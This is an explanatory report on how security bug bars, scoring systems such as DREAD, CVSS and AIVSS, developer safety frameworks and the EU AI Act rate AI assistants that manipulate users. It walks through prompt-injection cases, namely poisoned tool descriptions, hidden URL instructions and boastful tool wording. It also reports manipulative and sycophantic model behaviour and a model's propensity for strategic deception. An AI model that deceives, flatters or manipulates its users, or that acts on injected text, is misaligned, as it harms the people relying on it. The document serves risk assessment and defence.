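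It is less clear how far the results apply to ordinary life. King warns that behaviour in Google DeepMind's experiments doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The participants in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid, and 14 minutes of attention to a policy argument is more than most campaigns get. The stakes were also low, and someone who risks a $1 bonus on a chatbot's investment advice might be much more careful with their savings.

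In other ways, these experiments may understate how much assistants sway people. Participants had no history with the assistant, while a regular user may already trust one that has been right about many other things and remembers what they worry about. Ethics rules also prevent researchers from trying to cause serious harm or aiming manipulation at the people most vulnerable to it, so experiments are likely to miss the worst cases. The GPT-4o update shows that a manipulative habit can reach a very large number of people within days, but OpenAI has not said how many changed their minds or acted differently because of it.

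## How security teams score these flaws

Security teams rate flaws to decide which to fix first. Severity is how much harm a flaw can do when someone exploits it, and likelihood is the chance that someone will. Risk combines the two, and a rough estimate of it multiplies the harm from one incident by the expected number of incidents.

Suppose a flaw in the travel assistant lets a thief spend 2,000 euros on a customer's card, and the company expects this to happen about once a month. A second flaw lets a supplier use wording that diverts 3,800 bookings a month to a tool that charges 15 euros more per ticket. The first flaw is more severe because it can cost one customer 2,000 euros, but the second costs customers 57,000 euros a month in total. A team would fix the card theft first if it ranked flaws by severity, but not if it ranked them by expected loss.

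Published rating schemes give different weights to severity and likelihood. They also define harm differently, which matters a great deal for manipulation because a manipulated user may form a wrong belief or make a poor choice without any data being stolen.

### Microsoft's classification

Software companies often keep a "bug bar", a table that sets out how serious each type of flaw is. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an AI supplement to Microsoft's bug bar. It covered deliberate attacks such as corrupting a model's training data, copying a model, or using coloured light to make a self-driving car run a stop sign. The supplement came some years before assistants that read email and call tools.

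Microsoft currently classifies prompt injection under "inference manipulation", a category for attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model. The classification distinguishes three outcomes.

- The attacker takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, and the user doesn't have to do anything. Microsoft rates this Critical.
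- The attacker achieves the same thing but needs the user to click at least once. Microsoft rates this Important.
- The attacker can only influence or manipulate the output. This outcome has no clear severity rating in the table.

The company's security staff use the table as a guideline and also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. In the passport example, a flight-search firm collects passport numbers through a poisoned tool description. The rating could depend on whether the app asks the user to approve each search. If it does, the theft needs a click and looks Important, but it looks Critical if the user has turned on automatic approval.

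The third outcome covers much of what a manipulated assistant does to its user. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a scenario from Microsoft in which a finance analyst receives a link to what looks like a trusted news site, with instructions hidden at the end of the web address. When the analyst asks for a summary, the assistant reads those instructions along with the page, and the summary can be misleading or incomplete. The attacker may influence what the analyst decides, but gets no data and no access to the analyst's computer.

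Microsoft's rules support two conclusions about this case. The classification defines prompt injection as causing unintended output that results in "a specific security impact", and Microsoft (2025) says that only some manipulated output has such an impact. On that reading, a slanted summary might not count as a vulnerability. However, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced the first version of the classification, says that the company assigns higher severity when other users see the manipulated response or when it is used in decisions that affect them. The analyst sees the summary and may act on it, so this reasoning supports a higher rating.

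The announcement also says that getting text into a model's input counts as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Preference manipulation would often not qualify, because an assistant that picks the flight search tool with the most flattering description is still searching for flights, as the user asked.

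Other parts of Microsoft's classification grade leaks by how confidential the information is. A flaw that lets someone work out a copy of a highly confidential model from its answers is Critical. Inferring a sensitive fact about a person from confidential training data is Important, and inferring only that the person's record was in the data is Moderate. If the data is public, all of these drop to Low. The classification has no matching scale for how much a misled person had at stake, although a distorted summary could affect a minor choice, such as lunch, or a major one, such as a pension.

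Microsoft handles harmful content separately. It decides whether a reported problem is in scope for investigation but doesn't rate its severity. The closest category to manipulation is "information integrity", which covers false, misleading or incomplete content created to deceive or manipulate public understanding. This definition doesn't clearly fit an assistant that frightens a single anxious traveller using only true statements. Microsoft could still investigate such a case, because it says that its list of categories is incomplete and that it welcomes reports about societal harm. But a team that sorts its work by severity has no obvious way to prioritise an unrated problem.

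### What earns a reward

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Each company sets its own rules about which reports qualify, and fewer people will probably look for flaws that earn no reward.

Under its rules, one Microsoft programme typically pays nothing for prompt injection that leads only to decisions affecting the attacker. This makes sense because someone who tricks a chatbot into giving them bad travel advice has harmed nobody else. The announcement of the classification also put such cases out of scope and suggested reporting them to the product team as ordinary bugs.

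The programme also typically doesn't reward types of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating broad mitigations, and this second exclusion could matter more. Prompt injection is a general weakness that may never have a complete fix, so a strict reading could exclude many reports of it. But Microsoft reviews submissions case by case and doesn't say in its rules that it applies the exclusion this broadly.

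A bug bounty programme can rate a flaw that works by misleading a person, as Mozilla's 0DIN did with one that put false security warnings in Gemini's email summaries.

### Adding up five numbers

DREAD is an older method that Microsoft developed for ranking threats. It is named for its five inputs: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Huang and colleagues applied it to 57 threats to systems built on the Model Context Protocol. They scored each input out of 10 and added the scores, for a maximum of 50. A total of 1 to 10 is Low, 11 to 24 is Medium, 25 to 39 is High, and 40 to 50 is Critical.

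Their scores for preference manipulation and tool poisoning are far apart.

| Input | Preference manipulation | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 5 (information disclosure) | 10 (destruction of data or loss of the system) |
| Reproducibility | 0 (difficult or impossible) | 7.5 (easy) |
| Exploitability | 2.5 (needs advanced skills) | 9 (needs a web proxy) |
| Affected users | 2.5 (an individual) | 10 (everyone) |
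| Discoverability | 0 (hard to discover) | 10 (easy to discover) |
| Total | 10, Low | 46.5, Critical |

The reproducibility score of zero seems inconsistent with the experiments on tool choice, in which one boastful sentence was often enough to get a tool chosen. A rating of "easy", worth 7.5 points, would fit most of those results better, although Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception.

Changing reproducibility to 7.5 raises the total to 17.5, which is Medium. The score for affected users assumes one person installed the tool. If the travel company installs it for all its customers, a score of 10 is more reasonable and raises the total to 25, which is High. The original total is so close to the edge of its band that raising any one of the five inputs by a single step makes it Medium.

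The scores for two other inputs also look too low. Writing "the most effective tool" takes no advanced skill, although tuning an advertisement with a genetic algorithm might. The technique isn't obscure either. PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* describes a closely related one, the "Summarize with AI" buttons that businesses already use.

The score may be low because Huang and colleagues had a different attack in mind. Their list of threats describes preference manipulation as biased tool responses that gradually change how a model makes decisions. An attack like that could well be difficult to reproduce. But the experiments changed a tool's description, which the model reads before the tool returns anything. Elsewhere in the same paper, Huang and colleagues describe the direct version of that attack as a kind of tool poisoning. A rater could therefore give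 the same boastful sentence a score of 10 or 46.5, depending on which row they chose.

Huang and colleagues say they ranked threats to the model and to outside tools, including preference manipulation and tool poisoning, by the severity scores in an earlier list, "MCP Security: TOP 25 MCP Vulnerabilities", by the security company Adversa AI. The scores did not come from the paper's own experiments. Its tests on seven applications show that some poisoned descriptions work, which is good evidence for taking the attack seriously, but they don't support a score of 46.5 over, say, 38.

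Ratings also depend on which list a rater starts from. Huang and colleagues gave "excessive agency" (letting a model do too much on its own) a Medium score of 22.5 points. The security nonprofit OWASP now ranks it third among the risks to applications built on language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection gets the top rating in both, ranking first on OWASP's list and receiving the maximum 50 points in the DREAD scores.

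### Damage that the scale leaves out

DREAD has a deeper problem that correcting a few inputs doesn't solve. Its damage scale, as Huang and colleagues use it, runs from no damage through several kinds of exposed data to the destruction of a system. It has no level for a customer who overpays by 15 euros or a supplier that loses bookings to a rival's boasting. The 5 points for information disclosure describe preference manipulation poorly, since such manipulation needn't disclose anything.

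Suppose a rater gives damage a zero for that reason and scores the rest more realistically, with 7.5 for reproducibility, 5 for exploitability, 10 for affected users and, because the technique is publicly known, 8 for discoverability. The total is 30.5, which is High. A flaw that scored zero for damage and 10 for everything else would reach 40 and count as Critical, even though it hurt no one. This can happen because DREAD adds the scores. Multiplying harm by likelihood, as in a simple estimate of risk, would give a harmless flaw zero however easy it was to exploit.

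So the experiments undermine the reasons for the Low rating more than the rating itself. Low is still sensible when the rival tools are equally good, but when one is worse, none of the five inputs measures by how much.

The paper does include a threat closer to a person being misled. It describes "overreliance" as blind trust in a model's output that leads to security or decision errors, and rates it High, with 34.5 points. Most of those points come from how many people are affected, how easily the problem recurs, and how easily someone can exploit it. The other 8 are for exposure of people's non-sensitive data, which is again an odd way to describe a bad decision.

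### Why a misled person barely registers in CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Gomstyn and Jonker explain in *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* that each score comes with a vector string, a chain of text that records the characteristics behind the score. Anyone who disagrees with a score can therefore see which judgement to dispute.

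In version 4.0, one part of the vector describes how hard the attack is. It records, for example, whether the attacker can work over the internet, whether they need an account, and whether a user has to take part. The rest describes the impact in three respects:

- *confidentiality*, or whether the attacker can read things they shouldn't;
- *integrity*, or whether they can change things they shouldn't;
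- *availability*, or whether they can stop the system from working.

The rater judges each of these as high, low or none, first for the system that has the flaw and then for any other systems the damage reaches. The second set of ratings is useful for assistants because if someone hijacks the travel assistant and gets into the airline's booking system, the harm to that system counts too.

All six judgements are about systems. If an assistant talks its user into a bad decision, the user's computer, files and accounts may all be intact. The rater can record the assistant's wrong answer as a small loss of integrity, but can't record what the user did because of it. An attack also scores lower if it needs a user to take part, as attacks that work by misleading someone nearly always do.

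OWASP scored a case of this kind as an example for its own scoring system. An attacker uses a series of prompt injections to shift the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate results without triggering any monitoring. OWASP judged the attack difficult and dependent on active user interaction, with a low impact on confidentiality and integrity and no other impact. The resulting score is 2.1 (Low).

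OWASP's reasoning on user interaction is doubtful. It cites the conversation that the attacker must hold with the assistant, but that is the attacker's own effort. In another of its examples, a criminal uses a deepfake to extort money or information from a chief executive, and the interaction that counts is the victim's. Under that reading, the assistant example would score higher if the rater decided that the victim didn't need to do anything.

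The deepfake example scores 7.4, which is High, even though the attack deceives a person and the company's systems keep running normally. The score is higher because OWASP assumes the victim gives up sensitive data, which counts as a high impact on confidentiality. CVSS scores can therefore reflect deception that leads to a data leak. If the same deception led the executive to sign a terrible contract instead, the rater would find it much harder to justify a high score.

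### OWASP's scale for agents

OWASP created the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to address these gaps. It starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the assistant can do. OWASP reasons that a flaw in an assistant with memory and powerful tools can do more damage than the same flaw in ordinary software. Version 0.8 dates from March 2026, according to Ken Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026), and OWASP describes the system as open to revision.

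The rater scores each of ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). For the example assistant that gives inaccurate results, OWASP scored the factors as follows.

| Factor | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without a human's approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Reach and power of the outside tools | 0 |
| Language | Control through ordinary language | 1 |
| Context | Use of information about its surroundings | 1 |
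| Non-determinism | Different behaviour for the same input | 1 |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing its decisions | 1 |
| Persistence | Memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Ability to take on other roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Dependence on other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Ability to change its own goals, tools or code | 1 |

The factors add up to 6.5. The formula has two steps:

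uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default because attackers can write many of these exploits in plain language, so a demonstration is close to an attack. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

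In the example, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98. Adding the CVSS score of 2.1 gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1. AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS: Medium starts at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. The flaw's rating therefore rises from Low to High, and most of its score comes from the assistant's characteristics.

That High rating depends on a debatable half-point. Under OWASP's rules, an assistant scores 1 for self-modification if it can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code, and 0.5 if it can change only its own instructions or settings. OWASP gave this assistant the full point because it updates its own goal during the conversation, which sounds closer to the second description. With 0.5, the final score would be 6.7, or Medium.

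### What the uplift does to other flaws

Of OWASP's ten worked examples, the following four are closest to the kinds of manipulation that affect assistants and their users.

| Example | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4, Critical | 9.9, Critical |
| A deepfake helps a criminal extort a chief executive | 7.4, High | 9.3, Critical |
| An insider corrupts the stored documents an agent relies on | 5.8, Medium | 8.9, High |
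| An attacker makes an assistant give inaccurate results | 2.1, Low | 7.1, High |

Low scores rise the most because the uplift is a fraction of the gap between the original score and 10. All ten examples end up High or Critical, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. This is partly because OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, and partly because of the formula.

If an assistant's factors total 6.5, a working demonstration exists and there are no effective defences, the formula simplifies to 6.3 plus about 0.37 times the CVSS score. The minimum score is therefore 6.3, so no flaw in such an assistant can be rated Low. Two flaws that are six points apart in CVSS are only 2.2 points apart under this formula. If the assistant has strong defences, the mitigation factor lowers every score to between 4.2 and 6.7, so every flaw is rated Medium.

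These limits follow from keeping the same factor scores for every flaw. OWASP intends raters to score the factors separately for each flaw, which restores some of the differences between them. But however the factors are scored, the score before mitigation can't exceed 10, and strong defences multiply it by 0.67. A flaw behind strong defences therefore can't score above 6.7, even if a successful attack would be disastrous. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

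OWASP also warns that the difference between scores of 5 and 6 does not represent the same amount of harm as the difference between 9 and 10, so averaging scores is meaningless. It advises teams to treat flaws in the same band as equally urgent.

The system's practical advice may be more useful than its scores. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the assistant, for example by giving it fewer tools, a shorter memory or more human supervision, because fixing the individual flaw won't reduce the risk much. Teams can use the ten factor scores to decide which restriction to consider first.

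AIVSS rates a misled user more seriously than CVSS does, but none of its ten factors records how many people relied on the inaccurate results, what they used them for or what they lost. An assistant that gives wrong opening times for a museum and one that gives wrong doses for a medicine could have identical factor scores. The CVSS score that AIVSS starts from doesn't capture the difference either, because it covers only effects on systems.

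The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS for a related problem, jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system rates jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. These criteria suit cases where a user is trying to misuse a model, but they help little in rating cases where the model has misled the user.

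## How AI developers and European law rate the manipulation of people

Security teams rate one flaw at a time, while AI developers assess whether a whole model is so good at manipulating people that releasing it would be dangerous. Developers describe a level of ability in advance, called a capability threshold, and then test whether the model reaches it.

Suppose a hidden sentence in an email can make the travel assistant lie to its user about prices. A security team rates the flaw, and once the travel company fixes it, the rating no longer matters. But the fix doesn't make the underlying model any less persuasive. A capability test assumes that someone wants to misuse the model and that no safeguards stop them, so its result would be the same before and after the fix. The test determines only whether the model has reached a threshold, with no Low, Medium or High ratings. A model that has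 reached the threshold needs stronger safeguards before release.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan announced a level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps it. A model must meet three conditions to reach this level.

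- It can change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially.
- It can do this in "identified high stakes contexts", over the course of interactions with the model.
- The likely result is more expected harm "at severe scale" than in a world without generative AI.

The threshold covers only misuse, where someone deliberately exploits the model's abilities. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have been hard to classify as misuse, because nobody was using it to manipulate anyone.

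The third condition is the hardest to meet, and Google DeepMind sets no numerical threshold for "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, criticises the company for not explaining how severe harm differs from "significant" harm in the case of weapons. The difference is just as unclear for manipulation.

Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. A model that could persuade a few hundred people to hand over their savings might therefore fall below every threshold in the framework. Google DeepMind says its other safety practices address less severe risks and it may add more tracked levels later. It calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory" because research on severe harm from manipulation is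 at an early stage.

Google DeepMind could still sell a model that reached the threshold. It would first have to write a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal body would have to accept that case. The body may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

### Whether slow harm and social defences justify moderate security

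Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for the weights of any model that reaches a critical level. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can remove the safeguards. For manipulation, the company recommends "Security Level 2+", which includes protection against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups. It recommends the same level for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a higher one only for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

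The company says it does not ask for more in the case of manipulation because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

Some evidence supports the first reason. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again months later, about six-sevenths of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared, so anyone who wanted to change a country's politics this way would probably have to keep talking to the same people. But some harm is quick. A person can transfer their savings during a single conversation, and the flattering GPT-4o update reached a very large number of people within days. OpenAI limited the damage by withdrawing the update, which it could do because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer can't withdraw a stolen model, so even if the harm is slow and people have more time to notice it, the developer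 can't stop it.

The second reason is weaker. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't specify which social defences it means. Labels are an obvious candidate, but in Salvi and colleagues' experiments, a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce an assistant's influence on which books people chose. People's own suspicion is another, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that it was almost unrelated to how many false claims the model had made. Limiting the AI to human length and speed did remove its lead over trained debaters, but someone who stole the model would have no reason to keep a limit that the company had imposed on its own product.

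Cheap models could also let political actors target hundreds of thousands of social media users with personalised messages, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In FAR.AI's August 2025 results, four leading models tried to persuade people of controversial claims and conspiracy theories almost every time, but tried less often on clearly harmful topics. Newer GPT and Claude models did better, while Gemini got worse. These results show what models will attempt, not whether anyone would believe them.

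The best argument for social defences is that defenders can use the same technology. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) mentions research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. This approach works only on people who agree to the conversation. Defenders also have a better chance against a public campaign, which platforms and journalists can see, than against thousands of private chats.

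### What Google DeepMind found when it tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, so that it gets a warning before a model reaches that level. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company checked one model against the alert threshold for manipulation. Like Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the report's study of 610 people in the UK compared cards containing arguments with a model told to persuade.

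On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did. But it was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results were not near the alert threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, both when instructed to persuade and when asked only to help the user decide. This didn't count against it because the company bases its decision mainly on efficacy (how much people change), not propensity (how often the model uses such tactics). In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the threshold covers outcome harm but not process harm. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch disasters, but it means a model could become more manipulative with each version without getting closer to the threshold, as long as the extra manipulation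 didn't work.

The study is also an indirect test of the harm it is supposed to predict, because it measured whether people would donate to a cause or sign a petition, while the critical level refers to high-stakes contexts and severe harm. King reports that success at manipulating people in one domain doesn't predict success in another, so a modest result on donations is weak evidence about, say, investment fraud. Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and agents that can act, and is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation of deeply held beliefs.

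Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of openly harmful answers. Other outside testers, who checked among other things whether the model would deceive users or developers about its own actions, found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind treated this finding as evidence about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, rather than about manipulation. It judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at avoiding detection. Readers looking for evidence that an assistant deceives its users would therefore need to look beyond the section on manipulation.

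### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, originally listed persuasion among the dangers the company would check for before releasing a model. The highest risk level for persuasion covered content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the category in April 2025. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria.

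- *Plausible:* there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable:* tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe:* the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new:* nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the event has happened.

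OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and refers to its definition of severe harm, but it doesn't discuss each criterion. Several would probably be hard for persuasion to meet. The last criterion is close to Google DeepMind's point about slow harm, but it would exclude a slow harm that someone could still put right, whereas Google DeepMind keeps a threshold for manipulation and asks for moderate security.

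The definition of severe harm also covers political harm poorly. An AI campaign that changes the result of a national election may kill nobody, and it would be very hard to show that it cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet many people would consider it one of the worst things a persuasive model could do.

OpenAI argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of people who misuse its products. It also supports technical standards and laws that help people trace where AI-generated content came from.

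Specialists disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. But a safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous thought it reasonable to rely on terms of service. He said that manipulation is hard to test before release and is a vaguer and more ambivalent risk than help with weapons or hacking.

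Google DeepMind's human studies show that a developer can at least compare one model with another, though the anonymous researcher is right that testing is hard. The blogger thezvi makes a stronger objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that society should deal with ordinary persuasion but sees no social response that could cope with a model able to convince almost anyone of almost anything. He argues that such a framework is meant to watch for dangers long before they arrive. OpenAI did not even keep persuasion as a "research category", its label for possible dangers that need more study.

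Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents for legal reasons. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) each have three tiers of severity, but manipulation has none. OpenAI says that its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

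Monitoring shows what real users do, which no laboratory study can. It can detect a network of accounts spreading the same propaganda. But it seems much less suited to detecting that a model has become more persuasive in general, since each conversation may look normal and nobody has measured what users would otherwise have believed.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, citing concerns about hacking and models that escape their test environments, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In October it revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that "human agency" is now one of five core values, and that models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledges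 that its current models don't yet fully follow the new text. A model that did would be less manipulative, but the Model Spec describes intended behaviour and includes no test whose result would oblige OpenAI to hold a model back.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers companies that sell AI systems and companies that use them. Unlike a security rating, it doesn't require a technical flaw, so it can apply to a travel company that uses its own assistant to manipulate customers.

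Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of the following are true.

1. *The technique.* The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. *The distortion.* The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. *The decision.* People decide something that they would not otherwise have decided.
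4. *The harm.* This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

If the travel company instructs its assistant to tell customers that one seat is left when there are forty, the first three conditions look easy to meet, because the technique is deceptive, the false claim impairs an informed decision, and some customers buy a ticket they would not otherwise have bought. But if each customer loses 15 euros, the fourth condition is probably not met. If the assistant uses the same trick to sell a retired customer a worthless share in a holiday home for 40,000 euros, all four conditions are probably met.

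Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The aim or effect must again be to materially distort behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The technique need not be deceptive, and the provision has no separate condition about informed decisions. An assistant that uses only true statements to sell expensive loans to people in debt could therefore be covered.

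Both bans therefore depend on "significant harm". The Act's introductory text, which helps courts interpret the articles, refers to sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. It adds that harm can accumulate over time. A companion app that keeps someone talking for 80 extra seconds one evening does no significant harm, but doing so every night might significantly harm a lonely teenager who stops sleeping properly.

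The same text states that a company need not have intended the harm. The meaning of "purposefully" is less clear when a model picks up a manipulative habit from training, as GPT-4o did with flattery. Nobody at OpenAI chose flattery as a technique, although the company chose to reward answers that users liked. Ordinary advertising that obeys other laws doesn't count as manipulation in itself.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these bans are not binding, and only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means. The Commission recommends judging significant harm case by case, based on how severe the harm is, its context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. These factors are closer to a severity rating than anything in Article 5, and they cover much of what security scores leave out. But the Commission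 gives no points or cut-off, so careful lawyers could disagree about the same case.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act also has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop and others build into products. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These risks come from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely, affecting, for example, public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers who don't sign must still meet their duties under the Act.

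Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories to the Code must always assess. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A single conversation with a decision-maker could be enough to cause serious harm. For example, a model that deceived a finance minister about a bank might do more damage than one that misled a million shoppers.

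In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some Members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft of the Code that made it voluntary to consider whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The final version makes assessment of the risk mandatory for signatories but leaves developers some choice of methods. Google DeepMind runs experiments with human participants, while OpenAI prefers to monitor its models after release. If the Commission accepts both approaches, a signatory could meet its obligations without measuring how persuasive its model is.

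### Whose losses count

The table applies these instruments to three cases. In the first, an assistant deceives one retired customer into losing 40,000 euros. In the second, 3,800 travellers a month each pay 15 euros too much because of a tool supplier's wording. In the third, someone uses a model to change the result of a national election. The company frameworks and the Code rate models rather than incidents, so for them the table shows whether a model's ability to cause that kind of harm would count.

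| Instrument | Retired customer | Travellers | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's critical level | No | No | Probably |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No | No | Yes, but with no tier |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably | Doubtful | Possibly |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | If it exploited the customer's age or situation | Doubtful | Only if it exploited a vulnerable group |
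| Code of Practice | No | No | Yes |

The travellers do worst, although together they lose more each month than the retired customer does. OpenAI defines systemic risk to include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. At 57,000 euros a month, the travellers would take well over a thousand years to lose $1 billion, and their losses might not count as a single incident.

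The travellers have a slightly better chance under Article 5(1)(a), which mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", so a court might add up their small losses. Article 5(1)(b) mentions only harm to a person, which makes that argument harder. Neither provision fits the case well if the supplier's wording influenced only the assistant's choice of tool and the assistant told the travellers nothing false.

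The travellers' best protection may be the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices rather than the AI Act. The directive bans misleading claims that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they would not otherwise have bought. It does not require significant harm, so a false warning that only one seat is left could break the law even if it cost each customer only 15 euros.

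## Why reports are often rated low or rejected

### Five rejected reports

Before they published their tests of poisoned tool descriptions, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from tools | The library should pass on exactly what a server sends, and is the wrong place to validate it |
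| LangChain | Tool inputs that skip a format check | The code works as intended |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | Changes to a tool's declared inputs | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
| MCP's software development kit | Rug pulls | Applications should review tool calls and not rely on a notice that the attacker controls |
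| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Tool poisoning | Connecting a server is a trusted choice, and users should vet servers as they would any outside service |

Shaikh and Montaruli call the result an "accountability vacuum", in which the makers of each layer of software leave the problem to the makers of another. They object that people install servers from public registries, so an attacker only has to publish a malicious one and wait. They also point out that no model developer guarantees by contract that its models will resist injection.

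The rejections are weaker evidence than they seem that nobody takes responsibility for these risks. Only one of the five reports was specifically about tool poisoning. Microsoft's answer concerned AutoGen, while the experiments tested AG2, a separate project that grew out of it. None of the reports asked a model developer to fix a model, although in the same study some models were very resistant because of their training. The company deepset rejected the report it received but promised to explain the risk better in its documentation.

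Other vendors have given similar reasons for turning reports away, and most of those reasons are sound in some cases.

### Attacks that change only the assistant's words

Google's bug bounty programme for its AI products, launched in October 2025, excludes prompt injection and jailbreaks as "content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report these through the products themselves, with details of the model and the conversation. But the programme pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* gives planted text that makes Google Home unlock a door as a qualifying example. The exclusion therefore depends on the result of an attack rather than the technique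 used.

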